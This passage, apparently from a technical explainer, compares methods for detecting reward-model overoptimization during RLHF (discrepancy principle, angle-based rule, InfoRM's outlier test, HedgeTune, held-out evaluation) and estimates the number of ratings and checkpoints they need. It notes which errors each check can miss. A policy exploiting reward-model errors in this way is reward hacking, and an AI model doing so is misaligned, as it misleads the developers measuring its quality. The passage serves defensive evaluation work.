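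They don't say how many true rewards the calibration requires. Their main experiments had about 10 million because another reward model supplied them. If the ratings come from people or an expensive judge, developers can roughly estimate how many they need. With M rated ordinary responses, the estimate for best-of-n is about as precise as one from 2M/n ratings of selected responses. Matching the precision of 100 such ratings takes M ≈ 5,000 for n = 100 and M ≈ 50,000 for n = 1,000.

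Rating the selected responses directly takes only 100 ratings for each n, because one can select them with the learned reward before collecting any ratings. HedgeTune's single calibration therefore takes relatively few ratings when n is small, but testing a few values directly takes fewer when n is large.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it needs | Fresh judgements | Errors it can reveal |
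|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy principle | Noise level | None | Sampling error |
| Angle-based rule | Largest angle between the learned and true rewards | None | None directly; it guards against any within that angle |
| Second reward model | Separate comparisons | One set, often thousands | Sampling error and other errors the models don't share |
| InfoRM's outlier test | Responses from the starting policy and a cutoff for the MOP | None | Unusual responses, whether better or worse |
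| HedgeTune | True rewards for ordinary responses | About 5,000 for n = 100 | Errors the judge recognizes, if ordinary responses show them |
| Held-out evaluation | A judge | About 7,500 per checkpoint to detect a two-point fall | Errors the judge recognizes in current responses |

Fresh judgements can reveal the widest range of errors, but they can't correct a bias that the judges share with the people who made the original comparisons. Developers could have people with more time or expertise make some of the judgements, but each of those would be more expensive.

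Signals that are easy to compute can help decide when to collect fresh judgements. For example, a sudden rise in the MOP could trigger an evaluation, in which the judge would determine whether the unusual responses are better or worse. This would still miss errors that produce no unusual responses, so some evaluations should run on a fixed schedule.

The schedule doesn't have to be dense, because the true reward is fairly flat near its peak. Suppose developers save a checkpoint each time the KL divergence doubles, from 1 to 64. If the peak is in this range and the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues holds, at least one of the seven checkpoints has at least 96% of the highest possible gain. Collecting 1,000 judgements for each checkpoint takes 7,000 in total, which is fewer than it takes to test for a two-point fall at a single checkpoint.
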